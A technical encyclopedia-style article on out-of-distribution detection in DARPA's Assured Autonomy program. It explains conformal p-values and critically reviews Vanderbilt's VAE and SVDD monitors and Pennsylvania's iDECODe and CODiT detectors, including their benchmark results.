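# Out-of-distribution detection for learning-enabled components in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

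## What did DARPA ask for, and how can a monitor recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, inputs that are unlike its training data. In 2017 it became part of Assured Autonomy, a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The program funded universities and companies to find ways of assuring the safety of vehicles with learning-enabled components, which are parts, usually neural networks, that learned their behaviour from data. Teams at Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania both built their detection work on inductive conformal anomaly detection, a statistical method that limits how often a detector raises a false alarm.

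### A braking system in the rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated car whose emergency brake has two learned parts. One network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from the camera image. A controller, trained by trial and error with rewards, uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force. The goal is to stop between one and three metres short of the obstacle. The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, and all 8,160 training images came from settings between 0 and 20. On new images from that range, the distance estimate was off by 0.56 metres on average. In one run within the same range, the car started at 97 km/h, about 98 metres behind a stationary car, and stopped 1.98 metres from it.

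In another run, the rain setting rose above 20 after two seconds. The error in the distance estimate grew to almost 11 metres, the controller braked based on the wrong distance, and the car hit the one in front. The rain setting changes only the image, not how slippery the road is, so the failure was entirely in perception.

The network outputs a single distance in metres whatever the weather, so nothing in its output revealed the error. Image classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, but they are often wrong with high confidence on inputs outside their training distribution. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) starts from this well-known finding. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) uses the term "silent failure".

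The heavy-rain images are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning that they do not come from the probability distribution that produced the training data. The figure of 0.56 metres estimates the error on that distribution and cannot be used to predict the error on another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists the usual causes of a change in distribution, including more rain or fog than the designers planned for, failing sensors, gaps in data collection and the use of a vehicle in a country it was not built for. The paper also distinguishes what a vehicle's designers meant it to handle from what its network has learned. For example, the network may not have learned a rare traffic sign that the designers meant the vehicle to handle, if only a few training images contained it.

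### What the program asked for

Sandeep Neema, DARPA's manager for the program, also used a brake as an example when he briefed prospective bidders in August 2017. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) compares a manual brake-by-wire system with an automatic one that relies on a camera and a trained network. Engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual system but not for the automatic one. DARPA (2017) explained when announcing the program that existing safety standards assume a human in the loop and a machine that stops learning once it is deployed. Test driving could not provide the missing assurance either, because it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, according to an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cited in the briefing.

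DARPA instead wanted "continual assurance". The program's web page, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, defines this as assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time and then monitor, update and re-evaluate during operation, as the system and its surroundings change. The assurance is provisional because a proof about a neural network rests on assumptions about the world the vehicle will meet, and something on board has to check whether those assumptions still hold. The briefing's term for such a proof is "conditional evidence".

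The program had four technical areas. Design for assurance covered tools for building and verifying learned systems before deployment. Assurance monitoring and control covered software that runs alongside the vehicle's other software. Dynamic assurance was meant to keep the assurance case (the structured argument that a system is safe) up to date during operation. The fourth area supplied the test vehicles and challenge problems.

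OOD detection belongs to the monitoring area, for which Neema's briefing listed "monitors to detect data-distribution shifts" and ways to qualify a learning algorithm's performance as its environment drifts away from the one it was trained in. A detector meets the first need by signalling that the inputs have changed. It is harder to say whether it also shows how well the network still works, since the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly.

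The plan had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. One briefing slide shows monitoring overhead falling from 50% in the first phase to 30% in the second and 10% in the third. DARPA labelled that slide "illustration purposes" and told bidders to propose their own metrics, so the three figures should not be read as contract terms. The 10% figure probably mattered more than the others, because on the previous slide, which has no such label, DARPA asks bidders how they would get overhead below 10% of the resources the system normally uses.

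Gabor Karsai led Vanderbilt's team under contract FA8750-18-C-0089, with Xenofon Koutsoukos among the co-leaders. The procurement record, HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, dates the award to April 2018 and shows its value growing from $7.2 million to $9.9 million and its end date moving from April 2022 to August 2024. The project's page, Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, describes "assurance monitors", programs that run beside a learning-enabled component and assess how far its output can be relied on. According to the page, the monitors should miss very little while raising few false alarms. Insup Lee led Pennsylvania's team, which included researchers at the University of Virginia, under contract FA8750-18-C-0090. University of Pennsylvania's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical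 Systems* lists data shift monitoring among the project's lines of research. Both teams also worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle.

### From a strange image to a p-value

Many programs can score how strange an image is, but the score is hard to interpret on its own. If a detector returns 37.2 for the current camera frame, it isn't clear whether the car should brake. Inductive conformal anomaly detection, which Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman introduced in 2015, addresses this by comparing the score with the scores of images that the engineers know to be normal.

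The engineers first split their normal data into two parts. They use the proper training set to build the scoring program and keep the calibration set out of training. They need this separation because a network usually fits the images it was trained on better than new ones, so if new images were compared with the training images, every new image would look a little strange.

Next they choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. A simple choice is the average distance from the new input to its nearest neighbours in the training set, but that means storing the whole set on board and searching it for every frame. The Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania teams used trained networks to compute the score instead. Whichever score they choose, the engineers compute it once for every calibration example, before the vehicle is used, and store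 the results.

When a new input arrives, the monitor computes its score in the same way and counts how many calibration scores are at least as large. The conformal p-value is

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1)

and the monitor flags the input if p falls below a threshold chosen beforehand.

Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 calibration images for the braking system. Suppose 51 of them score at least as high as the current frame. The p-value is then 52/2,041, or about 0.025, so a monitor would flag the frame at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.01.

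The added ones count the new input as a member of the group it is compared with. They also keep p above zero, so with 2,040 calibration images the smallest possible value is 1/2,041, or about 0.0005. Cai and Koutsoukos leave the ones out of their formula, which would make the p-value in the example exactly 0.025. With so many images, the difference hardly matters at ordinary thresholds, but it matters at very small ones. Without the added ones, a normal frame that happens to score higher than every calibration image gets a p-value of zero and is flagged at any threshold.

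### What the method guarantees

If the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 2,041 scores. The numerator of the p-value is that rank, counted from the largest score (assuming no ties). At a threshold of 0.05, the monitor flags ranks 1 to 102, because 102/2,041 is just under 0.05 and 103/2,041 is just over. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 102 in 2,041, or just under 5%.

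This reasoning holds for any network and any shape of data, as long as the examples are exchangeable, meaning that they could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the threshold is an upper bound on the false alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that the monitor wrongly flags.

The bound does not cover missed detections. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the proof does not depend on how well the scoring program tells strange inputs from normal ones. For example, a monitor could use a new random number as the nonconformity score for each image, regardless of its content. The ranking argument would still hold, and the monitor would flag just under 5% of normal images, as promised, but it would also flag only just under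 5% of images from a downpour.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out that perfect detection is impossible where the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, since the same input could have come from either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no learning guarantee for OOD detection can hold for all distributions. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a monitor catches, and their results cover only the kinds of unfamiliar input tested.

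The false alarm bound also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, and they collect just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for n independent calibration examples and a threshold α, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 2,040 images and a threshold of 5%, the true rate is between roughly 4% and 6% for 95 calibration sets in every 100. Cai and Koutsoukos had only 127 calibration images for a second experiment, for which the same formula gives a range of about 2% to 9%.

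An alarm can also have causes other than an OOD input. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the input may be a rare example from the training distribution, or that the training examples may not have been independent draws from one distribution.

### Twenty frames a second

The simulated braking system takes in 20 camera frames a second, so a monitor that tests each frame separately with a 5% false alarm rate can raise, on average, about one false alarm every second. The stop described earlier lasted seven seconds, or 140 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of getting through it without a false alarm would be less than one in a thousand. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected single p-values because a detector that oversensitive would keep the vehicle from operating.

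The number of calibration images limits how far lowering the threshold can reduce false alarms. With 2,040 images, the strictest monitor that can still raise an alarm flags only frames that score higher than all of them. It would still average one false alarm every 2,041 frames, or about every 100 seconds, and it would miss any OOD frame that scored no higher than the highest-scoring calibration image. Lowering the threshold enough to average one false alarm an hour would require about 72,000 calibration images.

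The obvious remedy is to pool evidence across frames, so that a run of odd frames counts for much more than a single one. But even when the frames are independent, their p-values all depend on the same calibration set, which can distort the pooled result. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, has a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5% if both sets are large and it pools three times as many test inputs as there are calibration examples. The braking system would have to pool about five minutes of video to reach that ratio, and over 20 frames the distortion is tiny.

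The more serious obstacle is that successive video frames are not exchangeable. Each frame looks much like the one before it, and a road sign that is rare in the training data will raise the score of every frame it appears in. A test that treats the frames as exchangeable will count the same unusual object many times. Vanderbilt's main monitor avoids this at the first step by drawing several p-values from a single frame, and Pennsylvania's iDECODe combines several scores of a single input before computing a p-value.

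## How does Vanderbilt's monitor work, and how well did it do?

Vanderbilt's monitor obtains several p-values from one camera frame by reconstructing the frame several times. Cai and Koutsoukos built it around a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses an image to a limited number of random variables and reconstructs the image from them. They trained the VAE on the same images as the brake's distance network, all with little or no rain. A VAE trained only on such scenes should reconstruct heavy rain badly. Cai and Koutsoukos's 2022 paper, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, added a test on real driving data and showed reconstructions in which the rain on the ground is poorly drawn.

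### From one frame to ten p-values

The encoder half of the VAE takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 1,024 latent variables. The decoder half turns any particular set of values for those variables back into an image. Training maximises

E[log p(image | latent variables)] − KL(encoder's distribution, standard Gaussian)

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the encoder's output close to a standard bell curve.

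The encoder outputs a distribution rather than a single point, so the monitor can sample from it any number of times. For each new frame, the monitor draws N samples, decodes each into an image, and computes the squared error between that image and the frame. These N errors are the nonconformity scores. The monitor compares each score with the errors of the 2,040 calibration images to get N conformal p-values for the frame.

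### Combining the p-values

A martingale test turns the N p-values into a single number:

M = ∫₀¹ (ε·p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε·p_N^(ε−1)) dε

The formula works like a series of fair bets that the frame is strange. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the stake by 0.5/√p, which is 5 for p = 0.01 and about 0.7 for p = 0.5. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is 1, so betting that a normal frame is strange earns nothing on average. The integral averages over all values of ε, so the engineers don't have to pick one.

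If N = 10 and all ten p-values are equal, M is about 0.2 at p = 0.5, about 37.5 at p = 0.1, and about 180 million at p = 0.01. The natural logarithm of the last value is about 19.

A cumulative sum then carries the evidence from frame to frame. It starts at zero, and after each frame the monitor updates it to

S = max(0, previous S + log M − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. (The published formula adds M itself, but the experiments used the logarithm because M becomes so large.) The constant δ is the amount of strangeness the monitor forgives in every frame. One of the settings in the braking test was δ = 6 and τ = 156. Frames with p = 0.5 or p = 0.1 leave S at zero, because log M is below 6 in both cases. Frames with p = 0.01 add about 13 each, so the alarm comes at the twelfth such frame, after 0.6 seconds.

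An isolated odd frame therefore does little harm. In a normal run, the car passed a speed limit sign that the VAE could not redraw accurately. The p-values dropped and S rose, but both returned to normal once the sign was out of view.

Cai and Koutsoukos omit the 1 normally added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value formula. A single reconstruction that scores above every calibration image therefore gets a p-value of zero, which makes M infinite and triggers an alarm at once. If the 1s were included, ten p-values at the minimum of 1/2,041 would give a log M of about 44, and the alarm would take five frames.

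### Ten reconstructions, one frame

The betting argument guarantees that if the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, the average of M is 1 and the chance that M reaches any level c is at most 1/c. Cai and Koutsoukos stated in 2020 that the N p-values of a normal frame meet both conditions. But the p-values can't be independent, because all N reconstructions come from the same frame. If the frame contains a road sign that the VAE reconstructs badly, all N reconstructions will be bad.

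In 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos reversed the earlier statement, writing that the p-values "are not independent and uniformly distributed in [0, 1]". They argue that the test remains usable because the p-values "will be large" when the frame comes from the training distribution. This is too optimistic, because any one p-value should fall below 0.05 in about one such frame in 20, and when it does, the others will tend to be low as well.

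If all ten reconstructions of a frame had exactly the same error, M would exceed 180 million whenever their shared p-value fell below 0.01, which happens in one normal frame in 100. If the ten p-values were independent, the chance of M exceeding 180 million would be at most one in 180 million. The real monitor's chance lies somewhere in between, depending on how much the reconstructions of one frame differ, which neither paper reports.

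So M is a sensible measure of strangeness, but a threshold on it has no known false alarm rate. The cumulative sum does not restore the guarantee, since successive frames are not independent either. The Vanderbilt team promised a "well-calibrated false alarm rate" in the abstract of their 2020 paper, but that describes the test on a single p-value, which they had rejected. The alarm a vehicle would receive depends on δ and τ, both of which the team set by trial.

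Drawing more reconstructions reduces sampling noise but adds no new information about the road. It mostly raises the scale of M, so the engineers have to raise the thresholds to match. For a frame whose p-values all equal 0.01, log M is about 9 with N = 5, 19 with N = 10 and 39 with N = 20.

### Deep SVDD

The same papers test a second scoring network, deep support vector data description (SVDD), which does not reconstruct anything. It is trained to map normal images close to one central point, and the nonconformity score is an image's squared distance from that point after mapping. The engineers fix the centre beforehand and leave the constant terms out of the network's layers. Otherwise, the network could meet its training goal by mapping every image to the centre, normal or not.

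Deep SVDD gives one score per frame, so the monitor takes its N p-values from the last N frames. It computes M over this sliding window and raises an alarm as soon as log M exceeds τ, without a cumulative sum. With N = 10 and τ = 14, ten successive frames with p-values just under 0.02 would trigger an alarm.

Each p-value here comes from a new image, but neighbouring images are alike. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos assumed that frames within a short window are exchangeable. In 2022 they chose the window length by measuring how strongly the scores correlate over time. For the braking system, the mean correlation fell below 0.1 at time scales above nine frames, but adjacent frames can still be strongly correlated when the mean is low. Cai and Koutsoukos concede that the p-values may not be independent, but they still expect strange inputs to produce small p-values.

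### The braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 simulated braking episodes. The rain setting started between 0 and 10 in each episode and began to rise after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It kept rising for three to five seconds, by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, and could reach at most 60 on the simulator's scale of 100. In 108 episodes it stayed below 20, the limit of the training data, and in the other 92 it went above. The detection delay is the number of frames from when the setting passed 20 to when the alarm went off.

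| Detector | N | δ | τ | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| VAE | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| VAE | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| SVDD | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| SVDD | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| SVDD | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
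| SVDD | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| SVDD | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| SVDD | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

Neither detector missed any of the 92 OOD episodes at these settings, and the average delays were between 0.6 seconds and just over one second. With N = 10, the VAE's average delay was 18.65 frames. At the 97 km/h of the example run, the car covers about 25 metres in that time, out of roughly 98 metres available at the start. The VAE's delays hardly change with N, which is consistent with extra reconstructions adding little information. SVDD was faster at the longer windows, where every p-value comes from a different frame.

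The cumulative sum accounts for much of the VAE's success. Cai and Koutsoukos report that the values of log M for normal and OOD frames overlap by about 32% and that using M directly would cause many false alarms. Some overlap is unavoidable in this test because a frame with rain at 21 looks almost the same as one with rain at 19.

The low error counts probably somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do on new episodes. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay under 25 frames, and in 2022 they added a limit on false alarms. They describe no separate set of episodes for this search, so the table appears to report results on the same episodes they used for tuning. The search also needed examples of heavy rain, although both networks had learned from normal images alone. In another comparison in the 2022 paper, they tuned for zero false alarms and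 counted misses. The VAE missed one of the 92 episodes at N = 5 and one at N = 20, and SVDD missed one at N = 10.

The sample is also small. If the monitor's true false alarm rate were 2.7% per episode, it would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 108 normal episodes. Similarly, if it missed about 3.2% of out-of-distribution episodes, it would have a 5% chance of missing none in 92. If each normal episode lasted seven seconds, like the example run, all 108 would amount to less than 13 minutes of driving.

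### Real roads

The 2022 test used camera images from a Ford data set of drives in different seasons. The monitored network predicts how much the vehicle's heading changes between frames, which arrive seven times a second. Cai and Koutsoukos took one drive, recorded in cloudy weather on freeways, overpasses and bridges, and split its images into 3,556 for training and 889 for calibration. The OOD images came from another drive, in sunny weather on residential streets. They tested 50 normal and 50 OOD episodes, each 20 seconds long.

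Neither detector raised a false alarm in the main comparison. SVDD missed no episodes, and the VAE missed one at one of its six settings. Average detection delays ranged from 10 to 14 frames, or about 1.5 to 2 seconds.

The weather and the type of road changed together, so the result cannot show which of them the monitor detected. A monitor that responded only to houses and parked cars would have done just as well. The result also leaves unclear how the monitor would treat a second cloudy freeway. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled the frames of the first drive before splitting them, so most calibration images have a nearly identical image in the training set, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. This makes the calibration scores lower than they would be for a new drive, so an ordinary freeway could score as unusual by comparison. Calibrating on a separate drive in the same conditions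 would avoid the problem.

### Running time

On a desktop computer with a good graphics card, the network that estimates distance took 3.9 milliseconds per frame. Cai and Koutsoukos measured 19 milliseconds for the VAE monitor at N = 5, 37 at N = 10 and 75 at N = 20. SVDD took 2.2 milliseconds regardless of window length, because it processes each image only once.

They describe these times as "much smaller" than the interval between frames. That interval is 50 milliseconds for the braking system, so the claim is false at N = 20 and overstated at N = 10. New measurements in 2022 were somewhat faster, at 31 milliseconds for N = 10 and 65 for N = 20, but N = 20 was still too slow to keep up with the camera. The table gives delays in frames and does not include this processing time.

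At N = 10, the VAE monitor takes almost ten times as long to run as the network it monitors. That figure isn't directly comparable to DARPA's 10% overhead target, which referred to the resources of the whole system, but it is clearly a lot of computation for monitoring a small network. Some of the time may be avoidable. It grows in proportion to N, which suggests that the program made its reconstructions one after another, and a graphics card can often process several at once.

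Running the monitor quickly is harder on small computers. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, ran a variant of the Vanderbilt VAE on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. One detection took 347 milliseconds. Converting the network to 8-bit arithmetic and moving what they could to a plug-in accelerator increased the time to 492 milliseconds. Most of the decoder could not run on the accelerator, so intermediate results had to travel back over a USB cable. The conversion software also required them to remove some layers, which made the network larger, so a purpose-built version might be faster.

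A detector does not need a decoder if it looks for anomalies in the latent variables. Feng and colleagues converted one such detector, a Vanderbilt design that Easwaran had helped develop. The converted version took 21 milliseconds on the same hardware. SVDD also has no decoder, but they did not test it.

### Is reconstruction error a good measure of strangeness?

Feng and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also questioned the VAE's accuracy. They rebuilt Cai and Koutsoukos's network, trained it on driving video and measured its AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random normal one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

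On Synthia, a set of simulated drives, the network's best AUROC on any kind of OOD input was 79%. When Feng and colleagues drew artificial rain onto the Synthia images, its AUROC was below 50%, meaning that rainy frames tended to get lower scores than dry ones. On nuScenes, a set of real city drives, the network reached 87% on the same kind of artificial rain, compared with 83% for their own detector, which detects unusual motion. They suspect that white streaks stand out more against the darker nuScenes images.

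They then trained detectors on one set and tested them on the other. In six of the eight tests of the two older designs, Cai and Koutsoukos's and the Vanderbilt latent-variable detector, the AUROC was about 50% or less. Their own newer detector barely lost accuracy. This supports the worry about the Ford test that a VAE may learn what one place looks like along with the conditions the engineers care about.

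Feng and colleagues apparently scored each frame by its reconstruction error alone, without the martingale or the cumulative sum, so these figures do not measure the complete Vanderbilt monitor. Where the AUROC is well above 50%, adding up evidence over a second or so could greatly improve the result, as it did in the braking test. It will not help where the AUROC is below 50%, because the strange frames have unremarkable p-values and S stays near zero.

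A VAE can give a strange image a low score because simple images can be easy to reconstruct, even when the training data contained nothing like them. Feng and colleagues trained a VAE on handwritten Japanese characters and tested it on handwritten digits, and the AUROC was 50.4%, close to chance. A VAE trained on the digits instead separated the two sets clearly. Fog simplifies a street scene by hiding detail, so a monitor that relies on reconstruction error could plausibly miss it.

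Correcting the score for image complexity raised the AUROC for the digits to 93.9%. On driving images, the correction helped with darkness and with fog on nuScenes, but not with fog on Synthia. *Robust Outlier Detection by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that "lightweight remedies suffice" to make outlier detection with VAEs robust.

A low training loss also doesn't guarantee that a VAE will be a good detector. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, removed a growing share of the connections from a latent-variable detector on a small robot car. The AUROC dropped sharply after about 50% were removed, while the loss stayed roughly level until about 60%. They therefore recommend checking a compressed detector against a few OOD examples, even though its training uses none.

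A more recent objection applies to all OOD monitors. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) write that such monitors have "limited utility", because an unfamiliar input does not necessarily lead a vehicle to break a safety requirement. They did not retest Vanderbilt's detectors. Several of these researchers, including Ramneet Kaur and Insup Lee, had worked on Pennsylvania's OOD detectors for the program.

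## How does Pennsylvania's iDECODe work, and how well did it do?

Pennsylvania's detector, iDECODe, also takes several measurements of one input, but it adds them up before computing a p-value. Kaur and colleagues, some of them at the research institute SRI International, built it for single inputs such as photographs. They acknowledge support from Pennsylvania's Assured Autonomy contract. iDECODe transforms an image, for example by rotating it, and measures how accurately a network can estimate the transformation. A successor called CODiT does the same with short sequences of camera frames.

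### Equivariance

A model is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input changes its output in a predictable way. In symbols,

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

where g transforms the input x and g′ is the matching change in the output. If g′ changes nothing, the model is invariant. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph "cat" whichever way up it is would be invariant to rotation.

Some networks are equivariant to certain transformations by design, for every possible input. Others learn equivariance from transformed copies of their training data, and this learned equivariance may fail on other kinds of data. Kaur and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution.

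iDECODe describes two ways to measure equivariance error. One trains a classifier on transformed copies of the normal data and compares its class probabilities before and after a transformation. The other trains a network to estimate which transformation turned one image into another, and uses the error of that estimate. iDECODe used the second method for images, with a variational autoencoder that takes in both the original and the transformed copy.

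How well iDECODe detects unfamiliar inputs also depends on the error measure. Kaur and colleagues got relatively poor results when they compared class probabilities using the KL divergence. The network can assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for an unfamiliar image both before and after the transformation, so the divergence is small even though the network hasn't recognised the image.

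### The algorithm and its guarantee

For each new input x, iDECODe draws n transformations g₁, …, gₙ at random. It applies each one to x, measures the network's error, and adds the errors:

score(x) = error(x, g₁) + … + error(x, gₙ)

It then compares this sum with the sums for the calibration images to get one conformal p-value.

The comparison has to be fair. If the engineers had rotated the calibration images by a few degrees and then turned the new image upside down, its sum might be large only because the second task is harder. Kaur and colleagues therefore draw n fresh transformations for every calibration image and every new input, always from the same distribution. Each image and its own draws then form one random package. If the new image is normal, its package comes from the same distribution as the calibration packages, so its sum is equally likely to have any rank among theirs.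 This is all that the false alarm bound needs. (One fixed list of transformations for every image would also preserve the bound.)

iDECODe adds the n errors for an image before it does any statistics, so the errors don't have to be independent. This avoids the problem with Vanderbilt's martingale, which multiplies evidence from p-values that all come from one frame.

Because the draws are random, the same photograph can pass on one run and trigger an alarm on the next. The bound holds on average over both the draws and the images.

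More transformations reduce this randomness. An unfamiliar image may give a small error under one transformation, but it is less likely to do so under all five if five are drawn. The gain shrinks as n grows, because extra draws cannot remove the part of the score that depends on the image. If the network can estimate rotations of an unfamiliar object as well as those of a familiar one, even a hundred rotations will not distinguish the two.

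### Results on photographs

The main test took its normal data from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Kaur and colleagues trained the network on 45,000 of them and held out 5,000 for calibration. The transformations combined a change of scale, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and small shifts of the four corners. The OOD images came from five other collections.

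The table compares iDECODe with the softmax baseline, which uses only an ordinary classifier's highest class probability. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. "Caught" is the percentage of OOD images flagged at a threshold that lets through 90% of normal images.

| OOD images | AUROC, n = 1 | AUROC, n = 5 | AUROC, n = 20 | AUROC, softmax | Caught, n = 5 | Caught, n = 20 | Caught, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
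| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.9 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 87.9 | 93.8 | 97.1 | 55.7 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 79.5 | 86.0 | 87.9 | 89.9 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 82.2 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 70.3 | 73.7 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 72.6 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.8 |

iDECODe did very well on house numbers and badly on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar in style to CIFAR-10's but show different things. With n = 5, it missed more than half of them while wrongly flagging one normal image in ten. The regularities it relies on probably carry over: a network that can estimate how far a picture of a truck has turned can do much the same for a bus.

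The softmax baseline had a higher AUROC than iDECODe on LSUN and CIFAR-100, even when iDECODe used n = 20. But at the 90% threshold, iDECODe with n = 20 detected slightly more out-of-distribution inputs on both datasets. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all normal inputs, so a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better detection at a false alarm rate acceptable for a vehicle.

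The results for Places365 are puzzling because it consists of scenes, as LSUN does, yet iDECODe separated it almost perfectly. A difference in how the images were resized might explain this. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) first shrank all their images to the same resolution, because resizing artefacts can make the task trivial.

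The choice of transformations also changes the results. When Kaur and colleagues used only rotations, with n = 5, the AUROC rose from 78.0% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100 but fell from almost 100% to 88.2% on Places365. Engineers who don't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect have no obvious way to choose between the two sets of transformations.

Results can also depend on which dataset is treated as normal. At n = 5, iDECODe detected 40.8% of OOD images when house numbers were the normal data and CIFAR-10 was OOD, compared with 93.8% when the datasets were swapped.

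Kaur and colleagues drew calibration sets of 1,000 to 4,000 images from the 5,000 they had held out, five times for each size. On average, the false alarm rate stayed within the threshold, as the theory predicts. The bound also had little effect on detection, since the error under a single transformation gave nearly the same AUROC whether it was used directly or first turned into a p-value. Users of any rival score could get the same bound by keeping a calibration set.

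### One class at a time

Most earlier detectors of this type had been tested on a different task, in which one class of CIFAR-10 is normal and the other nine are OOD. Averaged over the ten classes, iDECODe reached an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. Using a single transformation gave 90.8%, so most of the result came from the network and its training rather than from adding errors across several transformations.

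CSI, a method that trains a network to distinguish normal images from altered copies of them, averaged 90.0% on CIFAR-10. Kaur and colleagues got that figure using a different network from the one in the CSI paper, which may have put CSI at a disadvantage. For CIFAR-100, they used CSI's published results. CSI averaged 89.6% there, compared with 80.7% for iDECODe, and did better on 19 of the 20 groups of classes.

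The iDECODe paper points out that iDECODe needs no OOD data in training, whereas CSI uses altered copies of images as OOD examples. This is a weak objection, because CSI makes those copies from the normal images, and iDECODe also trains on transformed copies.

### Sounds and adversarial images

To test iDECODe on audio, Kaur and colleagues divided 20 classes of recordings into four sets of five and treated each set in turn as normal. They hid random stretches of time or bands of frequency and measured how much a classifier's output changed. With n = 20, the average AUROC was 60.1%, compared with 55.3% for the softmax baseline. They call this result state of the art, though random guessing would score 50%. Each set had only 75 calibration recordings, so no p-value could be smaller than 1/76, or about 0.013.

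iDECODe did much better on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The AUROC was at least 95% for four kinds of attack on two classifiers. The attacks targeted the classifiers and not iDECODe, so they don't show how it would fare against someone trying to evade it as well.

None of these tests used data from a vehicle. They show that learned equivariance can distinguish some image datasets from others, but not that it would detect rain, fog or a failing camera.

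### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in 2026

Detection on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair has improved a good deal since iDECODe, mainly through networks pretrained on very large image collections. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and reports an AUROC of 91.8% with CIFAR-10 as normal data. At a threshold that keeps 95% of normal images, however, its method still misses 37.3% of CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as normal data instead, Barkley and colleagues reached 94.3% using an unmodified pretrained image model and no class labels. They also found that the choice of detector matters less as the pretrained model improves.

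These figures aren't directly comparable with iDECODe's, because its network was trained on only 45,000 small photographs. A pretrained model's training data probably included most of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-100, but it may not have included what a specialised undersea or military vehicle encounters. Engineers could still use such a model to compute the nonconformity score and keep the conformal bound.

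Comparisons with detectors that learn from sample OOD images need more care. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a simple linear detector on a network's features, with CIFAR-100 as normal data. Its AUROC was 94.5% when its training included other images from the OOD collection used in the test, and 74.7% when it included none from that collection. A score with no fitted settings got 80.8%. iDECODe's training uses no OOD images, so this problem doesn't inflate its results, although picking the transformations that work best on the test collections could inflate them to a lesser degree.

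### CODiT: from images to sequences

A detector that examines each frame separately will miss a camera that has frozen and keeps sending the same image, because each frame is normal on its own. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the idea behind iDECODe to windows of consecutive frames, usually 16.

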